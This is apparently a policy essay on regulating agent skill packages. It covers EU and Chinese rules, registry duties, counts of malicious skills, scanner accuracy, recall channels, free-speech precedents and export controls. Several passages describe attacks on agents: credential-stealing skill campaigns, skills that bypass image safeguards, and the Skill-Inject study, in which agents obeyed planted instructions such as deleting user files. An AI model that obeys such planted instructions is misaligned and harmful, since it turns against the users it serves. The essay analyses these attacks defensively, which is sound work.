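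Their other main criticism is what they call the many-hands problem. When many parties shape what an agent does, each sees only part of the risk, and nobody is responsible for all of it. Tool makers are the hardest case, since they often count as providers of neither a model nor a system. The Act deals with them mostly through contracts, and most published skills are exempt from even that requirement because they have free licences. If cv-rank marks down older applicants, its author has no duty to fix it, the German company may have excluded hiring as a use, and the shops may not know how to find the fault.

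Enforcing the rules also takes staff. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units with many other tasks. METR, a private organisation that tests advanced models mainly for the risks of agents, employs 30 people for that work alone. The Act gives victims no right to sue under it, so they can't use it to make up for weak enforcement and must turn to other laws, such as the Product Liability Directive.

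Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) provide material for a good reply in *AI Agents under EU Law*. They argue that the Act regulates what a system does, whatever its architecture. An agent's legal position depends on its field of work, its actions in the outside world and the people whose rights those actions affect. Its provider must therefore begin with a full inventory of those actions, along with the agent's data flows, connected systems and affected people. On this reading, the law takes account of packages, because both the connector to the bank and cv-rank belong in the inventory.

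This answers much of the artifact criticism. Article 25 can make the shops a provider because of a few pages of text, even if the model is unchanged. It is also not obvious that whoever wrote cv-rank should have duties, since the shops chose to use a stranger's file to decide who gets a job. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements, so a company should not be selling one.

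The ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images, which applies from 2 December 2026, also counts in the Act's favour. The ban can cover even a system with an innocent purpose if it readily produces such images and lacks adequate safeguards. Providers must take account of foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that they observe or others report to them. If a skill that bypassed an image agent's safeguards began to circulate, the agent's provider would have to respond, no matter who wrote the skill or where they lived. Lawmakers could extend similar duties to other harms.

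But they haven't yet done so, and the reply is much weaker outside the high-risk areas. Adding a skill that helps an agent break into company networks does not make a coding assistant a high-risk system, like those used for hiring or credit. The model's maker may have tested for cyberattacks under the Code, but the assistant's provider would mainly have to make clear that users are dealing with AI. A person who ran the skill for private purposes would not count as a deployer.

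## The view that registries should carry the duties

The EU AI Act puts duties on the companies that build and use agents, but not on ClawHub or SkillHub as hosts of skills. Many security specialists would put duties on these registries first. A registry receives a skill before its users do, so it can check the skill, label it, withdraw it and keep a record of who published it.

### Many authors, few registries

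By April 2026, 15,427 developers had published the roughly 50,000 skills then on ClawHub, according to Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). Officials could hardly supervise that many developers, let alone the even larger number of users, but ClawHub has only one operator. A duty on that operator would also help people whom other approaches miss. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home with an open-weight model has no service provider under China's rules and isn't a deployer under the EU's, but probably gets skills from a registry.

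A few accounts publish most of the malicious skills, so banning one account can remove hundreds. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills in a copy of ClawHub made on 20 April. By 15 July the registry's records showed only 23 of them, and everything from the two most active malicious publishers was gone. The study doesn't explain each disappearance, but the most likely reason is that moderators removed the skills.

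Li and colleagues call mandatory review before publication "the most direct mitigation" for skills that imitate popular names or fake their popularity. OWASP advises authors to sign their skills and monitor them for abuse after publication. In its report *ClawHavoc*, the Chinese security company Antiy judged ClawHub's button for reporting skills necessary but "far from sufficient". It wanted the checks that app stores have built up over years of attacks, including reviews before listing, automated analysis and spot checks by staff.

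Registry operators have taken on some of this work. OpenClaw audits the skills on ClawHub, and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, has brought in the security firm Snyk to scan submissions. Most of these proposals describe good practice, and making them legal duties would be a further step.

### Six possible duties

| Duty | What the registry would do | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Identify publishers | Check who is behind each account | ClawHub names an owner for nearly every skill, but in February 2026 it required only a GitHub account at least a week old |
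| Sign packages | Attach a cryptographic mark that ties a file to its publisher and reveals later changes | At least one curated registry; not general practice |
| Declare permissions | Make authors list the files, accounts and websites a skill needs | ClawHub compares declarations with contents; enforcing them is up to the harness |
| Scan | Run automated checks before and after listing | ClawHub, skills.sh and skillmd.com; not SkillsMP or skills.rest |
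| Recall | Withdraw a harmful skill and warn its users | ClawHub and skills.sh remove listings; copies already installed stay where they are |
| Pass recalls to mirrors | Tell other sites which copies to delete | No shared system exists |

The scanning row is based on *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which compared the checks on five sites. ClawHub's are the best documented. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub uses scanners from the chipmaker NVIDIA and from Tencent, whose SkillHub copied ClawHub. It also uses the malware-checking service VirusTotal and its own system, ClawScan, which weighs the results.

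ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's name, description and requested powers match what it does. The metric-recipes skill would pass this test unless its script also requested the user's email password. OpenClaw warns that an audit is "not a guarantee".

Signing and identification would solve a narrower problem. A signature can show that metric-recipes came from the same author as last month and that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but not that the author is honest. If a registry also knows who holds the signing key, though, a banned publisher can't return under a new username.

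### Counting malicious skills

Koi and Antiy reached very different counts for the same attack on ClawHub in early 2026. Koi (2026), a security company, disclosed on 1 February that it had checked all 2,857 skills then listed and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677.

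The totals differ mainly because Koi counted the malicious skills listed on ClawHub at the time, while Antiy counted all those that had appeared there up to 5 February, including packages that moderators had already removed. Attackers had also kept uploading between the two counts. The totals overlap, so adding them would count some packages twice. Dividing 1,184 by the 3,498 skills that remained after the clean-up would also be misleading, because most of the 1,184 were no longer among them. VirusTotal (2026) published a third figure, 314, for the most active account alone, and said it was still rising.

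Snyk's survey from the same week covers both ClawHub and skills.sh. Its technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, describes 3,984 skills and confirms malicious payloads in 76 of them. *Trust Without Verification* (2026), a commentary on the survey, adds that 534 had a critical security problem and 1,467 had a flaw of some kind. A headline by Snyk (2026) calls all 1,467 "malicious payloads", which overstates the confirmed number by a factor of nearly twenty. Most were weaknesses, such as careless handling of passwords, that an honest author could easily have left in.

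*Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) similarly reports that ClawHub's own signals marked more than 30% of the collected skills as suspicious or malicious. This figure counts warnings, and studies that checked for malicious skills found much lower shares.

| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update of 16 February | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | About 7.7% |
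| Snyk, February | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | 76 | 1.9% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, April | 66,157 on ClawHub | 627 | 0.9% |
| *MalSkills*, March | 150,108 in seven registries | 400 | 0.3% |

The falling share on ClawHub probably reflects both the clean-up and the many ordinary skills added since. The last two rows are minimums. *MalSkills* (2026), for example, scanned everything but checked by hand only the 620 skills the scanner flagged, so its count would exclude any the scanner missed.

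Even confirmed totals can exaggerate the variety of attacks. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that they came from a few large campaigns. After removing duplicates within and between six such collections, Yang and colleagues were left with only 193 of the 703 and judged 148 of those clearly malicious. This duplication helps registries, since moderators who recognise one copy can find hundreds more.

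### What agents do with a harmful skill

A malicious skill does damage only if the agent or its user follows the instructions. In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents follow such instructions. They planted harmful instructions in 23 otherwise normal skills, gave agents ordinary tasks that used those skills, and checked whether each agent carried out the harmful instruction. The benchmark has 202 instruction-task pairs.

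Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 8.5% of the plainly destructive instructions, such as deleting the user's files, and agents running GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini followed 68.3%, with other models in between. When they had no security policy to consult, agents followed between 41% and 79% of the instructions that were harmful only in some settings. These figures are the share of planted instructions that agents obeyed, and they do not measure how many published skills contain such instructions. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may well do better.

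Registries have trouble judging instructions whose harm depends on the setting. One told the agent to upload every edited presentation to a backup server, which is good practice if the server belongs to the user's employer but theft if it belongs to a stranger. ClawHub can't know which case applies to each user, but the employer can. When Schmotz and colleagues added a policy forbidding the action, the average rate for three models fell from 46.8% to 26.1%. Registry checks therefore can't replace limits set by the harness or the user's organisation.

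### How well scanners work

All scanners miss some harmful skills and flag some harmless ones. To measure both errors, Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, built SkillTrustBench, a set of 5,520 test cases drawn from 62,652 real skills, some with attacks added. Tencent's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?* reports that Cisco's scanner caught a good share of the malicious cases but wrongly flagged 24% of the safe ones. NVIDIA's scanner raised fewer false alarms but missed the most attacks. Tencent also ran its own scanner with different language models. With GPT-5.5, the scanner caught many attacks but wrongly flagged 18.67% of safe cases. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it raised very few false alarms but missed more attacks.

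Tencent makes one of the competing products, so an outside test is useful. Yang and colleagues ran six scanners on labelled skills from seven datasets. Cisco's, running with the Chinese model Qwen3.6, was the best of the scanners that registries use. It missed 4.9% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. A free scanner that no registry had adopted missed 7.0% and wrongly flagged 6.3%, a trade-off most registries would prefer. Rewriting that scanner's instructions improved its overall score in eight of nine tests, so part of the problem is fixable.

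ClawHub's three scanners did worse in a test by Xiong and Zhang, who had two reviewers label 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. Individual scanners found between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention. "Needed attention" is a broader category than "malicious", so these rates don't contradict the better ones. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills in the registry that all three had checked.

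Snyk reports much better figures for its own most serious alerts. It says they catch 90 to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and raise no false alarms on the 100 most popular legitimate skills on skills.sh. Popular skills are probably an easy test, and even for skills like these, no false alarms in 100 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

### What a flag is worth

Even a low rate of false alarms matters a great deal when most skills are harmless. In a hypothetical registry of 13,000 packages, about as many as Tencent first copied, 3% are harmful, and a scanner catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. These rates are assumed, not measured.

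| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 351 | 39 | 390 |
| Harmless | About 630 | About 11,980 | 12,610 |
| Total | About 981 | About 12,019 | 13,000 |

The scanner misses 39 harmful packages. It flags 981, but only 351 of those, or about 36%, are harmful. If just 0.3% of packages were harmful, as in the *MalSkills* survey, about 5% of the flags would be right, and a registry that automatically blocked every flagged package would remove about 18 harmless ones for each harmful one.

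Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few attacks. At the original harmful rate of 3%, if a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of harmless items instead of 5%, about 74% of its flags would be correct. *MalSkills* shows that something like this is possible, since people confirmed 400 of its 620 flags, or 65%. It also found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already claimed to screen.

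So a sensible duty to scan would also require people to review the flags. If each review takes ten minutes, one person would need about four working weeks to get through the 981 flags in the example. The registry would then have to keep up with new skills. ClawHub grew by about 350 skills a day last spring, which at the same rates would mean 26 flags and a little over four hours of work a day, not counting updates to older skills. A company could easily staff that work, but it is a lot to ask of volunteers.

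### Recalls that reach the copies

In July 2026, attackers on skills.sh published imitations of real skills that stole passwords and access keys. The campaign reached 1.7 million installations, although The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that this figure counts downloads, not victims. Li and colleagues report that the platforms removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing about them. Copies remained in other repositories, on sites that had mirrored the listing, and with everyone who had installed them.

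Li and colleagues conclude that recalls need a channel the skill format doesn't have. ClawHub could use such a channel if, for example, it confirmed that a fork of metric-recipes was secretly copying users' contacts.

1. ClawHub deletes the fork and publishes a signed notice with its name, the reason and a fingerprint of its files, a short code calculated from their contents.
2. SkillHub and other mirrors check the list of notices every day and delete any copy that matches.
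3. Each user's harness checks the same list at startup, switches off a matching skill and tells the user why.

Parts of this already exist. Koi's Clawdex tool checks installed skills against its own database of malicious ones. The notices could reach mirrors in China through the Chinese government's plan for sharing warnings about agents.

A mirror might ignore the list, through neglect or because its own government has told it to. The third step best addresses this, because a harness can warn its user even if the mirror has done nothing. But a fingerprint identifies only an exact copy. Changing one comma or translating the instructions produces a skill with a different fingerprint, which moderators would have to find separately.

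Registries for ordinary software have dealt with similar problems for longer. The two best known are npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. PyPI shows a fingerprint for each file and states whether the file has a verified record of its origin, but it doesn't require such a record. Version 2026.3.20 of the clawhub package, for example, is available "without provenance". Withdrawing a package also tends to work better on these sites, because developers' tools usually fetch packages from the registry by name, so new installations fail once the package is gone. Attackers still get through despite this longer experience, and the July campaign used a malicious package on PyPI alongside its skill.

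### Objections to relying on registries

People can share skills without a registry. SkillsMP, which runs no scanner, indexes more than four million skill files, mostly from GitHub, compared with 68,096 skills on ClawHub in July. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a search site like SkillsMP counts as a registry, and whether GitHub does. If the law covered only sites like ClawHub, authors who disliked the rules could publish elsewhere.

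Defenders can reply that criminals who want to rob strangers have to put their skills where strangers will find them. An email attachment or an obscure folder reaches few people. ClawHavoc worked because its skills appeared next to legitimate ones in a catalogue that people trusted. The top tenth of ClawHub's skills account for 47% of downloads, so checking the popular skills first would protect many users quickly. Attackers have inflated download counts before, so a registry would also need to guard against that.

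This reply is convincing for skills that attack the person who installs them, but much less so for skills that help their users attack someone else. Yang and colleagues define a malicious skill as one designed to compromise its user, and the scanners mostly look for the same thing. A skill that openly offers to help break into company networks could pass a test of whether its description matches its contents. ClawHub could still remove the skill under its separate rules on acceptable use, but a user who wants it would look for another copy and ignore every warning.

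Registries with users in several countries may also face conflicting demands. Suppose Chinese officials tell ClawHub to remove a skill that summarises news sites blocked in China, while American users want to keep it. ClawHub could remove it for everyone, hide it only in China, or refuse and risk being blocked there. Giving registries more duties makes them more useful to governments that want to suppress something. A partial solution is to limit the shared recall list to a few agreed reasons, such as stealing passwords or destroying files, and to state the reason in each notice. Governments could still order other removals under their own laws, but mirrors abroad would not automatically copy them.

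The cost to volunteers is harder to dismiss. ClawHub doesn't support paid skills, according to OpenClaw, so it has no sales revenue to pay reviewers. Users don't do the work for free either, as 78% of its listings have neither a star nor a comment. Xiong and Zhang point out that if a registry grows but its review budget doesn't, it can thoroughly check a smaller share of its skills. A legal duty to review everything might force small registries to close and leave only those run by companies like Tencent and Vercel.

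Lawmakers could avoid much of this by making the duties depend on size. A hobbyist who hosts 200 skills might only have to provide a contact address, remove skills they know to be harmful and follow the recall list. A registry with millions of downloads could also have to identify publishers, scan every version and employ people to review the flags. Scanning need not be expensive, since NVIDIA, Cisco and Tencent all publish scanners that anyone can use. Attackers would then have reason to move to small registries, but they would find fewer victims there.

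## The view that publication should stay free and harmful use be punished

Most skills are harmless, so a legal duty to review every one would mostly affect authors who have done nothing wrong. The alternative is to let people publish what they like and punish those who use a skill to do harm. American export law already does part of this by exempting published skills.

Most arguments for this view come from older disputes over encryption software and newer ones over open-weight models. In July 2026, after reports that US officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models, 77 organisations signed a letter defending open weights, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Anthropic told its critics it had never advocated a ban.

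### The case against licensing instructions

A skill is mostly prose explaining how to do a job. Someone could print out metric-recipes and pin it to a kitchen wall. If authors needed a licence to publish a skill, an official would decide which instructions people may read, and could use the same power to block writing the government simply dislikes.

Many skills that look dangerous also have honest uses. Security engineers attack their own employers' systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* quotes an early user of the Japanese company's agent product who gave it a single instruction and got a full security assessment, including tests for common website flaws. A criminal could give the same instruction. The difference is whether the system's owner agreed to the test, which a court can find out afterwards but a reviewer can't learn by reading the skill.

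Finally, refusing to supply something works only if people can't get it elsewhere. If Washington banned a class of American skills, users in Jakarta could turn to Chinese ones, and American officials would have less influence over what those users ran.

### Bernstein and Junger

The speech argument rests on two American cases about encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, in two short computer programs, and later in English instructions that followed the programs step by step. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them. The Commerce Department, which took over these controls in 1996, treated posting encryption code on the internet as an export but exempted printed code.

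In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression under the First Amendment, because they use it to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a manual because it can control a machine. The majority thought this argument would justify too much regulation. They wrote that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not give the government unlimited power to restrain speech in advance.

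The licensing scheme was therefore a "prior restraint", a requirement to get permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy. They faced no deadline once a case went to the President, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The judges did not decide whether a scheme with clear criteria, short deadlines and prompt court review would be lawful, or whether object code is expression. They said that much software surely is not.

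The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* reports that the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and in 2003 a district judge ended the case because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but that he would need a licence to export an electronic copy if it contained controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Courts still consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting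 it. The government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will directly and materially reduce it. The judges accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but they sent the case back without deciding whether it did here.

Junger argued in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* that his case became the leading precedent because the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion in Bernstein's. But *Junger* binds only federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. In the ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous*, a lawyer on Junger's side compared the result to the protection given to music and poetry. The comparison overstated the protection, since a government that wanted to ban a poem for its message would normally face a much stricter test.

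### Text addressed to a machine

Bernstein's English instructions are the closest thing in either case to a SKILL.md file. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit judges called them "if anything, nearer the heartland of the First Amendment" than the code. By that reasoning, the prose in metric-recipes has a stronger claim to protection than its Python script. Snuffle was also incomplete, like a skill, which does nothing without a model. Bernstein had left out a standard component, a hash function, and the program could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

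The main difference is speed, since a person in 1999 had to read Bernstein's instructions and write a program from them, whereas an agent can follow a skill within seconds. The dissenting judge in *Bernstein* thought encryption code was more like conduct than speech because its main purpose was to operate a machine. His argument fits a skill better than it fitted Bernstein's English instructions. Under *Junger*, though, the text would still have some protection, and its use in operating a machine would affect how easily the government could justify a restriction.

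A harder example is text that no person is meant to understand, such as a string of nonsense characters that makes a model ignore its safeguards. *Junger* protects code because people communicate through it, and the string communicates almost nothing, so a court might see it as closer to a lock pick than a manual. A researcher who printed the string in a paper about the model's weaknesses would have a better claim to protection. Neither case settles whether such strings are protected.

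The First Amendment restrains only American governments, so it doesn't stop ClawHub from refusing any skill or the Chinese government from blocking one. But if Congress barred ClawHub from listing a skill until an official approved it, the law would closely resemble the licensing scheme in *Bernstein*.

### Whether the June order produced open rivals

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, make the argument about alternative suppliers. They think the 12 June order against Anthropic's models showed foreign customers that they could lose access to American AI overnight, and that customers will remember this even though Commerce lifted the order. They describe three product launches as responses to the order. They oppose denying models to foreigners but want Washington to regulate AI more at home, so they share only part of the free-publication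 view.

| Product | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | Z.ai had released GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 | Paying subscribers got it on 13 June; the open weights followed on 16 June |
| Rio 3, from Rio de Janeiro's city government | The city announced a family of six open models on 2 April | The city published a further open model around 14 June |
| Fugu Ultra, from Sakana AI | A test version was running in April | General sale began on 22 June, as an online service without open weights |

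All three projects were under way before the order. *GLM-5* (2026), published four months earlier, described Z.ai's plans for open models that could run agents. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, and a model of that size cannot be trained quickly. When Rio de Janeiro City Hall (2026) presented its models in April, an official already spoke of not "depending on foreign platforms". That same month, Sakana AI was recruiting testers for Fugu in an earlier announcement also called *Sakana Fugu*.

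The order probably did affect the timing and the advertising. Z.ai launched its model on a Saturday, which companies rarely do, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* interprets the date as an attempt to exploit Anthropic's troubles. Z.ai promised "no regional limits, technical access without borders", as quoted in SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*. Sakana AI advertised Fugu as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", although Fugu passes tasks to other companies' models, which a government could also restrict.

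Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models from many companies. They write that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent "among the top models" in 2026. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, puts their share at a weekly low of 1.2 percent in late 2024 and a peak of nearly 30 percent in 2025. The 61 percent leaves out less popular models, so it can't be compared directly with the other figures, which are shares of all traffic.

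The order also came too late to explain the rise. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reported the figure on 25 February, more than three months before the order. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that total downloads of Chinese open models had overtaken those of American ones by August 2025, and that the gap exceeded 400 million by March 2026.

Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest that the older chip controls pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away. This is plausible, since Z.ai is on a US blacklist and purportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips, according to *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* in Tom's Hardware. But low prices would have attracted customers anyway. Willison found most hosts charging $4.40 per million tokens of GLM-5.2's output, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.8.

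The dates weaken the claim that the order created these rivals, but they support the broader argument, because customers who lost Fable 5 already had alternatives. They could also keep their packages. The Interconnects article reports that GLM-5.2 was easy to set up inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, although the session broke when the harness sent images to the text-only model. The article puts GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 204 days earlier.

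### Laws that punish harmful use

Punishing harmful use wouldn't require a new law about skills. Most countries already forbid breaking into computers and cheating people out of money, whatever tools the offender uses. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, punishes anyone who intentionally damages a computer without permission by knowingly sending a "program, information, code, or command," so a prosecutor wouldn't have to decide whether a skill is software or prose.

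| Law | Example involving an agent | What the authorities must show about the person's state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Computer crime (US) | Someone uses a flaw-finding skill to damage a hospital's computers | Intent to cause the damage |
| Wire fraud (US) | Someone has an agent send false invoices to pensioners | Intent to defraud |
| Sanctions (US) | A company's agent buys parts from a blacklisted supplier | Nothing for a civil penalty; wilfulness for a crime |
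| Data protection (EU) | A shop's agent copies customers' details to a stranger's server | Intent or negligence for a fine |

Free publication does not protect the attackers behind ClawHavoc, the campaign of malicious skills on ClawHub, because they published skills to rob the people who installed them, which made publishing part of the crime. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States has joined, goes further and calls for countries to punish people who distribute tools designed mainly for computer crime, if they intend others to use them that way. It exempts tools for authorised security testing. Someone who publishes a general flaw-finding skill for defenders should therefore be safe, even if a criminal later downloads it.

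### Where punishment falls short

Police have to catch offenders before courts can punish them. China and Russia do not extradite their own citizens, and neither has joined the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime. Many online criminals escape even in domestic cases. Suppose a thief expects to make $50,000 and has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being caught. A fine would have to exceed $5 million to make the theft unprofitable on average, and few thieves could pay it.

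Some harm is also permanent. A court can imprison someone who publishes a clinic's patient records, but it can't make the records secret again. When an attack would kill people, prosecuting the attacker afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing it.

An agent can also do damage that nobody intended. For example, a user might ask an agent to free up disk space, and a tidying skill might lead it to delete a client's files, which the skill's author may never have imagined. The client may be able to sue someone, but nobody has committed a crime that requires intent. Sanctions and data-protection law work better in such cases because they can penalise a company that meant no harm.

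Supporters of earlier controls think these gaps are too wide when the possible damage is very large. Graylin and Rosenwasser themselves accept that a model strong at hacking could help a hostile group attack banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. Even a seven-month delay before others catch up could give defenders time to repair the flaws such a model finds. Controls also don't have to be perfect. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single control, but would find it much harder to evade three at once: limits on computing power for training, restrictions on the queries people can run, and identity checks for users of advanced models in the cloud.

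Defenders of free publication can accept all three, since none restricts the text of a skill. The main disagreement is about people who run open-weight models on their own machines, where query limits and cloud identity checks have no effect. To stop them, a government would have to restrict the weights or the skills. The Interconnects article describes the idea of an open model as capable as Mythos as frightening, but presents a future in which one or two companies control all the strongest models as a greater worry.

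A ban on one exceptionally dangerous skill would be easier to defend than a licence for every skill. In an American court that followed *Junger*, the government would still have to show that the ban would reduce the harm, which would be difficult once SkillHub and a dozen forks had copies. The government would have a better case before publication, but officials would have to know about the skill by then.

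## How much ability lies in the package rather than the model

Banning a dangerous skill makes sense only if the skill adds something to what agents can already do. The other approaches also depend on how much packages add. If they add little, a government that controls models and chips loses little by ignoring skills. But if a free skill lets an open-weight model do the work of an export-controlled one, it undermines the control, and neither 4E091 nor the EU's one-third test would count the skill.

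People often conflate three claims about packages. There is good evidence that they raise agents' scores, mixed evidence that they let a freely available model substitute for a controlled one, and mostly indirect evidence that they spread dangerous abilities such as breaking into networks.

### The same agents with and without skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 agents, each pairing a model with a harness, on 87 tasks from eight fields. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist one to four hours. Each agent tried every task three times with the instructions alone and three times with an added folder of relevant skills that people had chosen for it, for a total of 9,396 runs. A program checked the results.

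With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. Every pairing improved, the least by 4.1 points and the most by 25.7. The paper also calculates a normalised gain, which is the share of failures that the skills removed:

*g* = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) ÷ (100% − pass rate without)

The average *g* was 25.5%, so skills removed about a quarter of the failures. The gain varied widely by field.

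| Field | Gain in points | With skills | Without skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
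| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

Li, Liu and colleagues think skills help most with specialised procedures that rarely appear in models' training data, and less with programming and mathematics, which appear often. The useful details are often small, such as where to find the official data or which format a file must have. On one computing task, agents succeeded once in 54 attempts without the skill and 51 times with it.

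Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four runs in 54, so chance may explain some of these cases. But the team also found real causes in the records of the runs. Some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy method or displaced a better one that the agent would otherwise have used. Others sent the agent to software that it couldn't debug. Long skills written as comprehensive documentation added only 0.7 points, while compact and standard-length ones added 19 or more.

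The 16.6-point average probably overstates how much a skill helps on an ordinary task, because the team rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 607 tasks from SkillsBench and two other collections, and found only a small average gain for each model.

The gain has lasted through at least one generation of models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that skills raised the average from 24.3% to 40.6% in the first version of SkillsBench. That version isn't strictly comparable with the current one because the tasks have changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that 79 of the 87 current tasks were also in an earlier set of 86.

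### Skills that models write

SkillsBench also tested three agents on the tasks using skills they had written themselves. All three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than they did with no skills. Some of the skills contained errors presented as fact, the agents never opened others, and writing them took effort away from the task.

However, a model's first draft of a skill is weak evidence of what it can write. *Skill∞* (2026) started from a generic skill and improved it automatically. On SkillsBench, agents passed 60.7% of the time with the improved skills, 56.4% with human-made skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills they simply wrote for themselves. So a country that blocked every foreign skill could probably make good replacements, at least for work whose results a program can check.

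### When nobody picks the right skill

In everyday use, agents have to find a suitable skill among many. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) made this search harder in steps, using 84 SkillsBench tasks and a library of 34,198 openly licensed skills.

| What Claude Opus 4.6 had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The right skills, with orders to load them all | 55.4% |
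| The right skills, to load if it chose | 51.2% |
| The right skills mixed with distracting ones | 43.5% |
| The whole library to search, including the right skills | 40.1% |
| The whole library to search, without the right skills | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

In the hardest condition, two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse than they did without skills. They seem to have wasted effort on instructions that didn't fit the task.

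Liu, Ji and colleagues also argue that the SkillsBench skills are close to solution guides. One task is to find the days on which certain rivers flooded. Its three skills contain instructions for downloading the water levels, the address of the official flood thresholds and code for counting the days. The SkillsBench team screened for leaked answers and required each skill to apply to a whole class of problems. Both sides can be right, since a skill can be useful for many flood questions and still contain nearly everything needed to answer this one.

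Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, call the hand-picked condition an upper bound on what skills contribute. It is a poor guide to what the average user gets, because that user's agent searches a cluttered library. Export controls exist mainly to stop determined groups, and the condition is a better guide to what they could achieve, because a group that wants a single ability can try skills for a week and keep the one that works.

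### What share of the gap a package closes

SkillsBench ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and GPT-5.5, a closed American one, in the same harness, OpenHands. Comparing the two is useful for testing whether packages can replace better models.

| Model | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 50.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% |

Without skills, GPT-5.5 scores 51.5 and DeepSeek scores 26.9, a gap of 24.6 points. Skills add 23.2 points to DeepSeek's score, closing about 94% of the gap with GPT-5.5 without skills.

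But GPT-5.5's users can install the same skills. When both models have them, GPT-5.5 leads by 17.2 points, so the package has closed only 30% of the original gap. The 94% should worry a government that uses controls to keep foreign users below a fixed level of ability. If the goal is to keep its own companies ahead, the 30% is somewhat reassuring.

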